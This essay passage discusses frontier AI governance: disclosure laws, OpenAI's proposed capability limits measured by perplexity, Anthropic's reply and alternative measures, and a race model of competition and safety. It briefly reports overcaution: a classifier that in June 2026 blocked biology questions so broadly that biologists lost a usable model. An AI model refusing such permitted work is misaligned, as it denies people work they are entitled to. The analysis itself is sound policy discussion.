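California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act already exists, and mainly requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and follow them. This makes it riskier for a company to break its promises quietly, but it doesn't stop a company from promising less. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit that law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Industry standards, such as the proposed scales for rating jailbreaks, give companies common terms, but there is no penalty for ignoring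 them.

In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident reporting, and for national and international standards that complement each other. The company's policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* favours slowing development where necessary, through joint action by AI companies and government measures that change their incentives. This fits the game, in which neither firm gains by slowing down alone.

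Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, made a more specific proposal on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They accept that commercial competition drives progress and gives people choice, but they want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company could pass each one only after showing that it had adequate safeguards.

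Such limits require a measure of ability. Pachocki had suggested perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is roughly as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so lower is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss.

Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures and acknowledged that they gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). In the race model, such openness is dangerous because teams that know more about each other take more risks. But Armstrong and colleagues also warned that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements. Publishing the figures therefore makes most sense if an agreement follows. Mowshowitz welcomed perplexity as a good candidate for one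 measure of progress and thanked OpenAI for sharing the information despite the disadvantage to itself.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures in return and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss is measured after the first stage of training, before the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems, so it misses much of what makes a model capable. Companies could also game it. A company that had reached the limit could also keep improving its products through more reinforcement learning, so competition would move there instead of slowing down.

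In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes publishing three other figures: how much of its AI research AI performs, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. It also plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and check these numbers. Three measures would be harder to turn into one limit, but a company would also find it harder to satisfy them just by shifting effort between stages of training.

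The race model suggests a further risk in common limits. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the next team. At full enmity, reducing that lead from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers the leader's chosen safety level from 0.5 to 0.1. Common limits would make the leading companies wait at each limit until their safeguards were ready, which would give slower ones time to catch up. If the agreement then broke down, the race would resume with the companies closer together, and the leader would have more reason to cut corners than before.

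Capability limits also wouldn't settle most disputes between customers and sellers. Two companies could respect the same limit and still compete by loosening their classifiers or keeping fewer records. A law could cover those safeguards too, but it might set them at the wrong level. If a law had required every seller in June 2026 to block biology questions as broadly as Fable did, biologists would have had no other frontier model to use, and Anthropic would have had less reason to narrow its classifier in August. A better rule might specify a result, such as how often a model must withstand a standard set of attacks. Companies could then compete to meet that standard with the fewest false positives.
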